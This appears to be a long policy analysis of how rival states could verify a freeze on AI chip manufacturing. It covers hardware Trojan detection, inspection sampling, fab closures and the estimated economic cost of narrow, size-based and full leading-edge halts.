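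They used chemicals and mechanical tools to expose the chips' lowest layers, then took thousands of pictures with an electron microscope. Software lined up the pictures with the layout and compared them one standard cell at a time. It found 37 of the 40 changes, including every one at 90, 65 and 40 nanometres. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells. The software also raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or about one in 3,000.

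Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) analysed the same pictures in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, using a new method that compares the positions of the vertical connections in each cell. It missed none of the changes and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But some cells with different functions have their connections in identical places, so this method can't tell them apart even in a perfect picture. The 28-nanometre chip had the most such pairs, and Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with finer processes. Designers could avoid these cells, and leaving them out of a 28-nanometre test design made it only 0.013 per cent larger.

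These experiments were about sabotage, where changing a handful of cells can do harm. Turning an approved phone or gaming chip into an accelerator would require adding tens or hundreds of thousands of multipliers, plus the memory and wiring to supply them with data. Swapping a few cells would not help if the freeze already rated each die as if every circuit on it worked.

This matters because comparing a whole accelerator with its layout would be impractical. The picture of Bochum's 65-nanometre chip combines 4,225 microscope images, and Help Net Security's *How to combat hardware Trojans by detecting microchip manipulations* gives the inspected area as about two square millimetres. At the same magnification, a die the size of an H100 would need about 1.7 million images, and its finer transistors would require higher magnification. The process is slow and expensive, and it destroys the chip.

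Inspectors could examine a few random patches of a die instead of the whole die. If 5 per cent of the die differed from the approved layout, 60 patches would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that didn't match.

The experiments stop at 28 nanometres, so they give no detection rate for the 3- and 5-nanometre chips that a freeze would mainly cover. Large blocks of memory and arithmetic should be recognisable on those chips even where single cells are not, but someone would have to test this before two rival governments relied on it.

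### How many samples inspectors would need

A few clean samples don't clear a whole batch. A dishonest foundry could make a second set of masks and use it for only some of the chips, as *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) explains for the case of sabotage. The number of samples therefore depends on how small a diversion the inspectors want to catch:

chance of missing it = (1 − share of wafers diverted)^(number of wafers sampled)

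The table applies this to the 180,000 wafers a month that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines could reach in late 2026, assuming each diverted wafer yields 20 working Rubins.

| Share diverted | Wafers a month | Rubins a month | H100-equivalents a month | Random samples for a 95 per cent chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1,800 | 36,000 | 320,000 | 300 |
| 0.1 per cent | 180 | 3,600 | 32,000 | 3,000 |
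| 0.01 per cent | 18 | 360 | 3,200 | 30,000 |

Diverting 1 per cent of a fab's wafers would supply enough chips to fill one of the largest data centres of 2025 every month, and 300 samples would probably reveal it. At 60 patches each, those samples would take 18,000 images, about four times as many as Bochum combined for one chip. If the fab diverted 0.1 per cent of its wafers for a whole year, 300 samples a month would have a 97 per cent chance of catching at least one.

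Sampling would probably miss anything much smaller, so inspectors would have to detect it by checking the mask store, the wafer counts and the packaging records. The calculation also assumes that inspectors choose samples at random from everything the fab makes. If the host could steer them towards certain wafers, even thousands of samples would prove little.

### Checking a fab that has closed

Barnett and colleagues grade how ready each method is for use. They give fab inspections a "medium", meaning they would take significant effort to put into practice, and verified shutdown a "high", meaning no technological hurdle remains. They call these grades "preliminary best estimates" and did not base them on trials in real fabs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, co-written by one of the same researchers, rates fab inspections more favorably, as highly feasible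 within a year using cameras and interviews. It seems safe to conclude that a closed fab is easier to check than a working one, but not that a working fab is too hard to check.

Barnett and colleagues would verify a shutdown with satellite images and electricity monitoring, since a working fab gives off heat and needs a constant supply of power, chemicals and staff. These signs are harder to interpret if the owner hopes to reopen the plant, because the air filters and some machines have to keep running to protect the equipment. Power use would fall, but not to zero, and a satellite couldn't show whether one production line was still working.

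Inspectors could quickly confirm on a visit that a fab had closed. They could put numbered seals on the lithography machines and return now and then to check them. They wouldn't need to see a register of designs, take samples or observe production. An EUV machine weighs about 200 tons and is the size of a school bus, so nobody could remove one unnoticed. PauseAI says these machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, can be switched off remotely. A rival state would still want the seals, since whoever can switch a machine off remotely may also be able to switch it back on.

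The Chemical Weapons Convention is also a precedent for closing plants permanently. States declared 97 production facilities under it, and Scher and colleagues report that most have since been verifiably destroyed.

The harder problem is deciding which fabs to close. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala report in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (2024) that the Chinese foundry SMIC makes both a Huawei phone processor and the Ascend 910B accelerator on 7-nanometre-class processes. Export controls prevent SMIC from buying EUV machines, so it uses an older type of lithography that is also used to make less advanced chips. The United States would probably not accept a halt at 5 nanometres and below, because it would close TSMC's best fabs and leave SMIC's 7-nanometre production running.

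A halt that included 7 nanometres would still miss some AI chip designs. PauseAI points out that Groq used a 14-nanometre process for its accelerators. Closing every fab that could make a useful AI chip would therefore mean closing factories well behind the leading edge that supply cars and household electronics. Closure would leave fewer fabs to inspect, but wherever states drew the line, inspectors would still have to visit the working fabs just behind it to make sure nobody had upgraded them.

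States would also have to watch for new fabs under either approach. Barnett and colleagues rate readiness for this as "high", and Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex.

### Trade secrets and rival approvals

The need for secrecy is a serious argument against keeping fabs open. The United States has tried for years to keep advanced chipmaking out of Chinese hands, and a reciprocal agreement could bring Chinese inspectors to TSMC. Legal penalties show how valuable this knowledge is. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Industry Week in Review* reports that a former employee of the equipment maker Tokyo Electron was sentenced to ten years in prison for violating TSMC's trade secrets.

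Inspectors could learn fewer of a fab's secrets if they stayed away from the machines. Baker considers direct inspection of chipmaking equipment possible, but more disruptive and riskier for secrets than inspecting chips soon after production. Cameras at the exits and in the mask store would show what goes in and out without revealing the temperatures, gases and timings the process uses. Inspectors have continuously monitored some of a rival's facilities before, under START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union.

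Samples are more sensitive, because a sharp picture of a 3-nanometre transistor would interest any competitor. Dorschel and colleagues mention infrared imaging, which leaves the chip intact but shows less detail. Less detail makes sabotage harder to find, but it could help here if the picture showed large blocks of multipliers without showing the transistors inside them.

The layouts could stay mostly secret as well. A fab could divide each approved layout into 10,000 tiles and give the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each one. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the tile, but it would no longer match if the tile changed. The inspectors would then choose 60 patches on a sampled die and ask for only those 60 tiles, or 0.6 per cent of the layout. Repeated samples of a popular chip would slowly reveal more of its layout, so a neutral laboratory might have to make the comparisons.

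The states would still have to agree on who approves chip designs. Under the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any large training run, and either can refuse. If the same rule applied to chip designs, China could hold up Apple's next phone processor and the United States could hold up Huawei's. The earlier estimate for foundries suggests that the number of designs is probably manageable, but either state could use each review to delay a competitor. The states would need strict deadlines or a neutral panel, and they would have to trust software that neither side could secretly alter.

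### Which kind of freeze would break down first

Closing whole fabs would avoid these disputes, but it would give states more reason to break the agreement, because it would cause much larger economic losses than a narrow freeze and hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. A government that reopened a fab could also say that it only wanted to supply carmakers and hospitals, which might well be true, whereas it would have no such excuse for restarting accelerator production under a narrow freeze.

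On the other hand, a working fab makes it easy to withdraw from a freeze. The machines and staff that print phone chips can also print accelerators, so a country that had kept the masks and a stock of HBM could probably ship new ones in well under a year. For a similar reason, *If Anyone Builds It* proposes tighter limits on the sale of chipmaking equipment than on the sale of AI chips, because a country could otherwise join the treaty, build up a supply chain and then leave.

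A closed fab would take longer to restart, because its engineers would find other jobs and its machines would need repair and recalibration. Even a running fab depends heavily on outside suppliers. Patel and colleagues estimate that a complete ban on equipment and service containing any American content would leave Chinese fabs badly handicapped, or even unable to operate, within six months. Recovery would be slower still if states dismantled the machines and the industries that supply them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to copy the whole supply chain.

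This delay protects a freeze against sudden withdrawal, but it also makes the freeze harder to agree on. Barnett and colleagues want governments to be able to reverse a halt once AI is safe, which would be difficult if the fabs were gone. Each side would also fear that the other could restart faster. TSMC's most advanced processes would probably be harder to revive than SMIC's older ones, so equal closures could leave China in a stronger position than before.

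### Separate fabs for permitted chips

Rival states probably wouldn't have to close every fab to detect large-scale cheating. But they would have good reason to close some, because spare capacity would make it easier to cheat on the freeze or leave it. As a compromise, they could make all the permitted chips in a few well-monitored fabs and seal the rest.

Arms control has used separation in this way. START I banned intercontinental missiles from space-launch sites, which made them easier to monitor. Scher and colleagues would likewise keep AI chips apart from most other hardware in data centres.

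Die size would be a practical way to divide the work among fabs. Some fabs could make only chips with dies of 150 square millimetres or less, such as phone processors. A camera that counted the dies on each wafer would detect any accelerator of the usual size. It would miss a small die packed with multipliers, so inspectors would still need to take some samples. Large gaming, server and car chips would go to fabs with permanent inspectors and far more sampling.

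AI takes just under 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026, by the earlier estimate, so a narrow freeze could idle more than half of those lines. Sealing the idle lines would stop foundries from using them to make gaming chips for AI clusters. It wouldn't take any capacity from phones or cars, and a country that withdrew from the agreement would have fewer lines to convert.

Separate lines inside one fab would offer much less protection. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC fabs joined by a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that carries wafers between the buildings. One fab makes advanced chips and is under US sanctions. The other can import many more machines because it officially runs only older processes. Patel and colleagues argue that the two are effectively a single fab. They also describe an unrestricted company building a clean room across the street from a restricted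 chipmaker, and warn that machines delivered to a warehouse can later go to any fab. They conclude that export officials should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable.

But those officials had to rely largely on what companies told them. Treaty inspectors could have the bridge closed or count every wafer that crossed it, and check the serial numbers of machines on both sides. Separation could work if each permitted fab had its own building, exits and mask store, and inspectors watched any remaining link to another plant.

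Foundries can currently move an order to another fab when a machine breaks down or demand changes, but under this system they would need the inspectors' approval to move the masks. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. The same rule for masks could delay a phone launch, so the agreement would need a faster procedure for breakdowns.

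## What would a narrow or a broad freeze cost?

The cost of a freeze depends on how much of the chip industry now serves AI, and that share grew quickly in 2026. World chip sales reached $517.7 billion in the third quarter, 24 per cent more than in the second, according to *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (Chen, 2026). *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that WSTS, the industry's statistics body, expects sales of $1.8 trillion for the whole year. That is more than twice the 2025 total. Memory accounts for $1.02 trillion of the forecast, and logic chips, which include processors and accelerators, account for $464.5 billion, according to *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元，2027年冲击2.6万亿美元* (凤凰网, 2026).

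The research firm Gartner (2026) forecasts that AI data centres will buy 36.5 per cent of the year's chips by value. That is about $568 billion of the $1,555 billion it forecasts for the whole market. The sum covers memory, CPUs, network chips and power chips as well as accelerators. Nvidia earns most of the accelerator revenue. In the quarter to 25 October, its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, or 93 per cent of its total.

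TSMC's revenue was $46.7 billion in the third quarter. High-performance computing brought in 68 per cent of that, phones 21 per cent and cars 4 per cent (黃, 2026, *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*). Phones had brought in 29 per cent in 2025. The 2-nanometre process accounted for 8 per cent of wafer revenue, 3 nanometres for 33 per cent and 5 nanometres for 28 per cent, so a halt at 5 nanometres and below would stop 69 per cent of wafer revenue. TSMC's total revenue was $40.2 billion in the second quarter (TSMC, 2026), and it forecasts $52.3–54.3 billion for the fourth (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*), which would bring the year to about $176 billion.

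The estimates below are of sales lost in the first full year without the banned chips, based on 2026 prices and spending. That year would begin some months after governments ordered a freeze, because chips already in stock or in production would probably still ship. The estimates leave out the dangers a freeze is meant to prevent and the discoveries that more AI might have made.

### Data centres that nobody would build

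Data-centre investment includes the price of the chips, so adding lost accelerator sales to lost investment would count the same money twice. It's simpler to start with the investment.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720–740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Some of this pays for warehouses, ordinary servers and other things that don't need accelerators. If a freeze stopped 50 to 80 per cent of the four companies' spending, and other buyers, such as smaller cloud companies, AI developers and Chinese firms, cancelled spending equal to 25 to 50 per cent of the amount stopped, the total loss would be $460–880 billion a year.

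A separate calculation gives a figure inside this range. The Semiconductor Industry Association and the consultancy Deloitte expect over $4 trillion of investment in data centres through 2028, including up to $2.8 trillion for chips, according to I-Connect007. If chips make up 70 per cent of that investment, Gartner's figure of $568 billion for chips implies about $810 billion of total investment in 2026.

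Those data centres would also have sold AI services. Each $100 invested has to earn perhaps $30–40 a year to repay itself over about five years with some profit. Machines installed steadily through the year run for half of it on average, so the lost services come to $70–175 billion in the first year and more in later ones. This estimate assumes that investors are right about demand. The loss would be smaller if they are building too much, because a freeze would prevent some bad investments, and larger if AI is worth much more to its users than they pay for it.

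Existing accelerators would keep working, and their owners could charge more for them. Research that already runs on them, such as weather modelling and medical imaging, could continue, but scientists would have to outbid companies for time on the machines.

### Share prices and credit

One advocate of a halt on accelerators alone accepts that it would cost trillions, and puts the market value of American companies with medium or high exposure to AI at around $20 trillion. If their shares fell by 20 to 40 per cent, investors would lose $4–8 trillion. Nvidia could account for much of that loss. It earns about $260 billion a year at its latest rate, so it would be worth $5.2 trillion at an assumed price of 20 times earnings. Nearly all of that value depends on chips that a freeze would ban.

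But a fall in share prices does not by itself destroy factories or jobs. EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026) reports that the PHLX index of chip companies fell 12.25 per cent on 5 November 2026, two days after the industry had reported a 147 per cent rise in September sales. Falling share prices harm the rest of the economy when people feel poorer and spend less. Economists commonly estimate that people spend two to four cents less a year for each dollar of share wealth they lose, so a fall of $4–8 trillion would cut spending by $80–320 billion a year.

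Cloud companies might suffer less than Nvidia, because they would save hundreds of billions of dollars in planned spending and the accelerators they already own would become scarce. Loans to finished data centres full of working accelerators might become safer, but lenders could lose most of what they lent to data centres still waiting for their chips.

A freeze could also hurt suppliers. Nvidia has promised to buy $390 billion of supplies, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The $390 billion equals about six quarters of Nvidia's current profit. If Nvidia had to honour these contracts, it would pay for wafers, memory and packaging it couldn't use. If a government order released it from them, the loss would fall on the memory makers and packagers, many of which have built new plants to meet Nvidia's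 orders.

"Trillions" is therefore a fair description of what shareholders would lose, and of the investment lost within two or three years. If companies have spent about a quarter of the $4 trillion by the end of 2026, a freeze from January 2027 would put some $3 trillion of planned spending at risk by the end of 2028. "Trillions" is probably too high for a single year's lost output, unless falling share prices set off a banking crisis. Builders, electricians and engineers who had worked on data centres would eventually find other work, so the economy would lose less than the value of the cancelled orders.

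A freeze would cost more the longer it is delayed. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Deloitte expect annual sales of AI data-centre chips to reach $1.2 trillion, about twice Gartner's figure for 2026. I-Connect007 gives the date as 2028, and Electronics360's *SIA* (2026) gives 2029.

### What other buyers would get back

AI's demand for memory has already made phones and PCs more expensive. HBM and ordinary DRAM start on the same kind of wafer, so memory makers that produce more HBM have less capacity for everything else. AI servers also use large amounts of ordinary DRAM and flash storage. In April, Gartner (2026) forecast that average prices would rise by 125 per cent for DRAM and 234 per cent for flash in 2026, with no meaningful relief until late 2027. The shortage then worsened, and by August Gartner had raised its forecast of memory sales for the year from $633 billion to $837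 billion.

Early in 2026 the market researcher IDC forecast that phone shipments would fall about 13 per cent that year and that the average phone would cost about 14 per cent more. Forecasts for PCs were similar, with shipments down by about a tenth and prices up by about 17 per cent. The effects are greatest for cheap devices, because memory makes up a larger share of their cost and their buyers are less able to pay extra.

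WSTS's figures imply that memory sales rose by about $790 billion between 2025 and 2026. If factories made 20 per cent more memory, higher prices account for about $745 billion of that increase. If buyers outside AI data centres took half the memory by value, they would have paid about $370 billion of the amount due to higher prices.

A narrow freeze would reverse much of the increase. If HBM takes 20 to 25 per cent of DRAM wafers, switching those wafers to ordinary DRAM would raise ordinary DRAM output by 25 to 33 per cent. The switch would take several months, because a memory wafer spends about three months in the factory. It would still probably end the shortage sooner than Gartner expects.

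Lower prices, though, would mostly transfer money from memory makers to phone and PC buyers. If Samsung and SK Hynix make 60 per cent of the world's memory by value and prices fall far enough to return sales to their 2025 level, the two companies would lose about $475 billion a year, equal to a quarter of South Korea's output. South Korea would therefore have more reason than almost any other country to oppose a freeze.

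The world as a whole would gain the phones and PCs that people couldn't otherwise have bought. A 13 per cent fall in phone shipments means about 160 million fewer phones, worth $32 billion if most are cheap models at $200. A 10 per cent fall in PC shipments means 28 million fewer machines, worth $17 billion at $600 each. A freeze might restore between half and all of this combined loss of about $50 billion a year in its first year, which would reduce its estimated cost by $25–50 billion.

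Much of the capacity freed by a freeze on AI accelerators would sit idle. Epoch AI's estimates imply that accelerators used about 400,000 of the world's 3.2–3.5 million 3- to 5-nanometre wafers in 2025. At TSMC's 3-nanometre plants, AI chips now use about 105,000 wafers a month, worth $25 billion a year at $20,000 each. If 80 per cent of the 600 phone chips on each wafer worked, those wafers would yield 50 million phone chips a month. The world buys only about 25 million premium phones a month, and those phones already have processors. Phone makers would still get better prices and shorter waits.

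### Adding large chips

The cost of a size-based freeze depends on the limit. This estimate applies the American limit of 30 billion transistors per package to every customer. At 3 nanometres, that stops any die larger than about 150 square millimetres.

Ordinary servers would make up the largest part of the added cost. Most new server CPUs are well over the limit if it counts every die in the package. If the limit applied to each die separately, AMD could keep making many of its server processors, because it builds them from dies of less than 100 square millimetres. The estimate assumes that companies spend $150–250 billion a year on servers for websites, databases and other ordinary work, and that 30 to 60 per cent of those sales would stop. Buyers would keep their existing servers for longer or buy models with older or smaller processors.

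Nvidia sold $8.2 billion of products outside data centres in its latest quarter, an annual rate of about $33 billion. These include gaming cards, workstation cards and car chips, which Nvidia doesn't report separately. Mid-range gaming cards would fail the test along with the top models, so 60 to 90 per cent of this revenue could disappear.

Large laptop chips and workstation processors would also stop being made. If 25–50 million people a year buy such machines at $2,000 and would settle for something 30 to 50 per cent cheaper, makers would lose $15–50 billion a year in revenue. A video editor or an architect would lose working time worth more than the price difference.

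A narrow freeze would stop many of the largest new supercomputers, because they use AI accelerators. A size-based freeze would also stop supercomputers built only from CPUs, at a cost of perhaps $5–15 billion a year. It would stop the large chips in network switches and some driving computers too. Carmakers could replace one large chip with several smaller ones, but they would have to redesign the electronics and repeat the safety tests.

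### Which products need the newest processes

A full leading-edge halt would leave most kinds of chip in production. Memory makers have their own processes and could continue, as could makers of single transistors and diodes, optical parts, and sensors. TelecomLead's *WSTS Raises Semiconductor Forecast* gives expected 2026 sales of $33.2 billion for single transistors and diodes, $44.2 billion for optical parts, and $21.5 billion for sensors. Washing machines, medical devices and factory equipment mostly use chips made with processes at least ten years old.

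Most chips in a car are of this kind too. They control the engine, brakes, airbags and windows, and carmakers value long life and low price over speed. Driving computers and some dashboards use newer chips, but in many models on the road these are 7- or 8-nanometre chips, which a halt at 5 nanometres would not affect. The estimate assumes that 5–10 million cars a year, at $30,000 each, depend on newer chips. Carmakers could sell some of these cars with an older driving computer or fewer features, so it assumes they would lose 10 to 40 per cent of the sales.

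Phones would account for most of the added loss. The world buys about 1.1 billion a year at an average of roughly $520, or about $570 billion in total, and nearly all the expensive ones have processors made at 5 nanometres or below. PC sales add perhaps $250 billion. Under a full halt, some buyers would keep their current device and others would buy one with an older chip. The estimate assumes that 30 to 60 per cent of phone and PC sales would disappear in the first year.

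The table adds up the three cases, in billions of dollars.

| Sales lost in the first year | Narrow freeze | Size-based freeze | Full leading-edge halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre investment, including accelerators | 460–880 | 460–880 | 460–880 |
| AI services | 70–175 | 70–175 | 70–175 |
| Ordinary servers | 0 | 45–150 | 75–200 |
| Nvidia's products outside data centres | 0 | 20–30 | 25–35 |
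| PCs and workstations | 0 | 15–50 | 75–150 |
| Supercomputers built from CPUs | 0 | 5–15 | 5–15 |
| Phones | 0 | 0 | 170–340 |
| Cars | 0 | 10–30 | 15–120 |
| Network and other equipment | 0 | 10–25 | 20–50 |
| Extra phones and PCs from freed memory | −50 to −25 | −50 to −25 | 0 |
| Total | 480–1,030 | 585–1,330 | 915–1,965 |

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the totals equal about 0.4–0.9 per cent of it for a narrow freeze, 0.5–1.1 per cent for a size-based freeze and 0.8–1.6 per cent for a full halt. The low end of each range combines every low guess and the high end combines every high guess, so the true figure is likely to be nearer the middle. The ranges leave out the drop in spending that follows a fall in share prices, and they assume that AI investment would have stayed at its 2026 level without a freeze. If it would have grown by 40 per cent in 2027, a narrow freeze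 would cost $0.7–1.4 trillion.

A narrow freeze costs about half as much as a full halt. A few years ago it would have cost a small fraction as much, but AI now brings in so much of the industry's revenue that stopping accelerators alone causes much of the loss. The two cases differ more in who loses money than in how much is lost. In a narrow freeze, the losses fall mainly on investors, chip companies and data-centre builders, while phone and PC buyers gain. In a full halt, households and ordinary businesses lose too.

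### Would consumers notice?

One advocate of dismantling the advanced chip supply chain argues that consumers would give up little besides AI, because phones and laptops have barely improved in recent years. This is true of a narrow freeze, which would even leave many consumers better off by making memory cheaper.

When applied to a full halt, the argument overlooks the need to replace old phones. People buy most new phones because the old one broke, its battery wore out or its maker stopped sending security updates. If phones last four years, about a quarter of users need another one each year, even if it is no better than the last. A full halt would close the factories that make today's phone chips, so replacement phones would need chips from older production lines.

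A phone with a 7-nanometre chip from 2018 or 2019 would suit most people well enough. But TSMC earns only 10 per cent of its wafer revenue from its 7-nanometre process, against 69 per cent from newer ones, and other products already use the 7-nanometre lines. Phones would be in short supply while designers spent a year or more reworking their chips for the older process and foundries spent longer expanding it. After a few years, consumers might have given up little besides AI and some battery life, provided that governments had let foundries expand their older factories. That expansion would also give more capacity to anyone who wanted to make accelerators on older processes.

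### The car-chip shortage of 2021

Carmakers cancelled chip orders when sales collapsed in early 2020, and foundries gave the capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics. When demand for cars came back, carmakers could not get enough chips. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that they would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year and lose $210 billion in revenue.

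At around $550 of chips per car, the missing vehicles would have contained about $4 billion of chips. The lost vehicle sales were worth about fifty times that, because a carmaker can't sell a car without its brake controller, however cheap the controller is. An estimate of the cost of a broad freeze based on chip revenue alone would therefore be far too low.

But the chips missing in 2021 were mostly made on old processes, which none of the three freezes would affect. Applying the $210 billion to a full leading-edge halt would therefore count cars that would still be built. The shortage is a better guide to what would happen if carmakers couldn't get driving computers, though they can often leave out a driver-assistance feature, which they can't do with the brakes. The revenue figure also overstates the harm to carmakers, because they raised prices and sold more of their expensive models.

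### Estimates of a Taiwan disruption

In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that electronics makers would lose about $490 billion from a year without Taiwan's foundries. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated in 2022 that a blockade of Taiwan would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, with companies that depend on Taiwanese chips losing up to $1.6 trillion in yearly revenue. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over the island would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, and that a blockade would cost 5%.

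Rhodium's $1.6 trillion estimate for a blockade of Taiwan falls within the range for a full leading-edge halt, but partly by coincidence. A blockade would be worse than a planned halt because it would also stop Taiwan's older processes, which make many of the cheap chips needed to build cars and appliances. But the estimate predates the AI boom, so it includes little of the data-centre investment that makes up about half the cost in the table.

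The $10 trillion figure is a much poorer guide. It includes fighting, sanctions and the collapse of trade with China, none of which would follow from a freeze the major powers had agreed on. It also assumes a sudden shock, whereas governments could announce a freeze months ahead so that phone makers and hospitals could build up stocks. The same warning would also let AI companies hoard memory and accelerators.

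### Idle factories

TSMC could survive even a full halt for years. Its operating profit is 58.7 per cent of revenue, so its costs in the third quarter were about $19.3 billion. If it lost 69 per cent of its sales and cut no costs, it would take in about $14.5 billion and lose $4.8 billion a quarter. It holds NT$4.02 trillion (roughly $126 billion) in cash and securities, enough to cover that loss for more than six years. In practice its costs would fall, since an idle fab uses fewer chemicals and less power. The loss also includes depreciation on machines that TSMC has already paid for, which uses no cash.

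In a narrow freeze, TSMC might roughly break even. If AI accounts for 50–60 per cent of its quarterly revenue, it would keep the other $19–23 billion. Weaker companies with one main product would do worse. A packager that borrowed to build lines for HBM, or a supplier that makes parts only for accelerator servers, could fail within months.

Governments that wanted the option of a quick restart could pay to keep closed fabs in working order, with clean air, warm machines and a core of engineers. If this cost a quarter of normal running costs, the bill for TSMC's leading-edge plants would be about $13 billion a year, much less than the lost sales.

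### How long a restart would take

Two shutdowns in 2021 show how long a chip factory can take to recover from a short stop. In February, a winter storm in Texas cut power to Samsung's factory in Austin. The factory took more than a month to return to normal, and Samsung lost about 71,000 wafers and several hundred million dollars. In March, a fire damaged part of a clean room at a plant owned by the Japanese chipmaker Renesas, which needed about a month to restart production and three to reach its earlier output. In both cases, the staff stayed, suppliers were open and engineers worked around the clock.

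A line that had been sealed but maintained might run again in one to three months. The first finished accelerators would follow several months later. After two or three years without maintenance, a restart would more likely take one to two years, because engineers would have to repair the machines and gradually restore the share of working dies.

Keeping staff would be the main difficulty. An advanced process depends heavily on people who know from experience how a particular machine behaves and which small change in one step causes faults in another. Most of them could stay under a narrow freeze, making phone and PC chips on the same processes, but some would never return after a full halt.

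If the buildings and machines were gone, restarting would require rebuilding them. TSMC began work on its first Arizona fab in 2021 and did not start volume production there until late 2024, even though it had suppliers, engineers in Taiwan and a proven process to copy.

### Progress that a pause would delay

Even a narrow freeze would slow the development of new processes, because AI customers now pay for most of it. TSMC planned to invest $60–64 billion in 2026. At the third-quarter rate, its phone business brings in about $39 billion a year, which couldn't support investment on that scale.

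Progress in chip processes wouldn't have to stop. In 2019, before the AI boom, TSMC had total revenue of about $35 billion, nearly half of it from phones, and invested about $15 billion. It still brought out a new process every two years or so. Phone and PC makers could probably fund steady progress again, with fewer factories and longer gaps between generations.

A full halt would do more lasting damage. Engineers improve a process by running large numbers of wafers through it and tracing the faults, so they can't finish the next generation in a laboratory while the current one stands idle. Companies that drop out also find it hard to return. GlobalFoundries, then one of the few foundries near the leading edge, gave up its 7-nanometre process in 2018 because of the cost and has not come back. After a three-year halt, phone, car and server chips might be four or five years behind where they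 would have been, and makers of lithography machines and specialised chemicals might have lost the customers they needed to stay in business.
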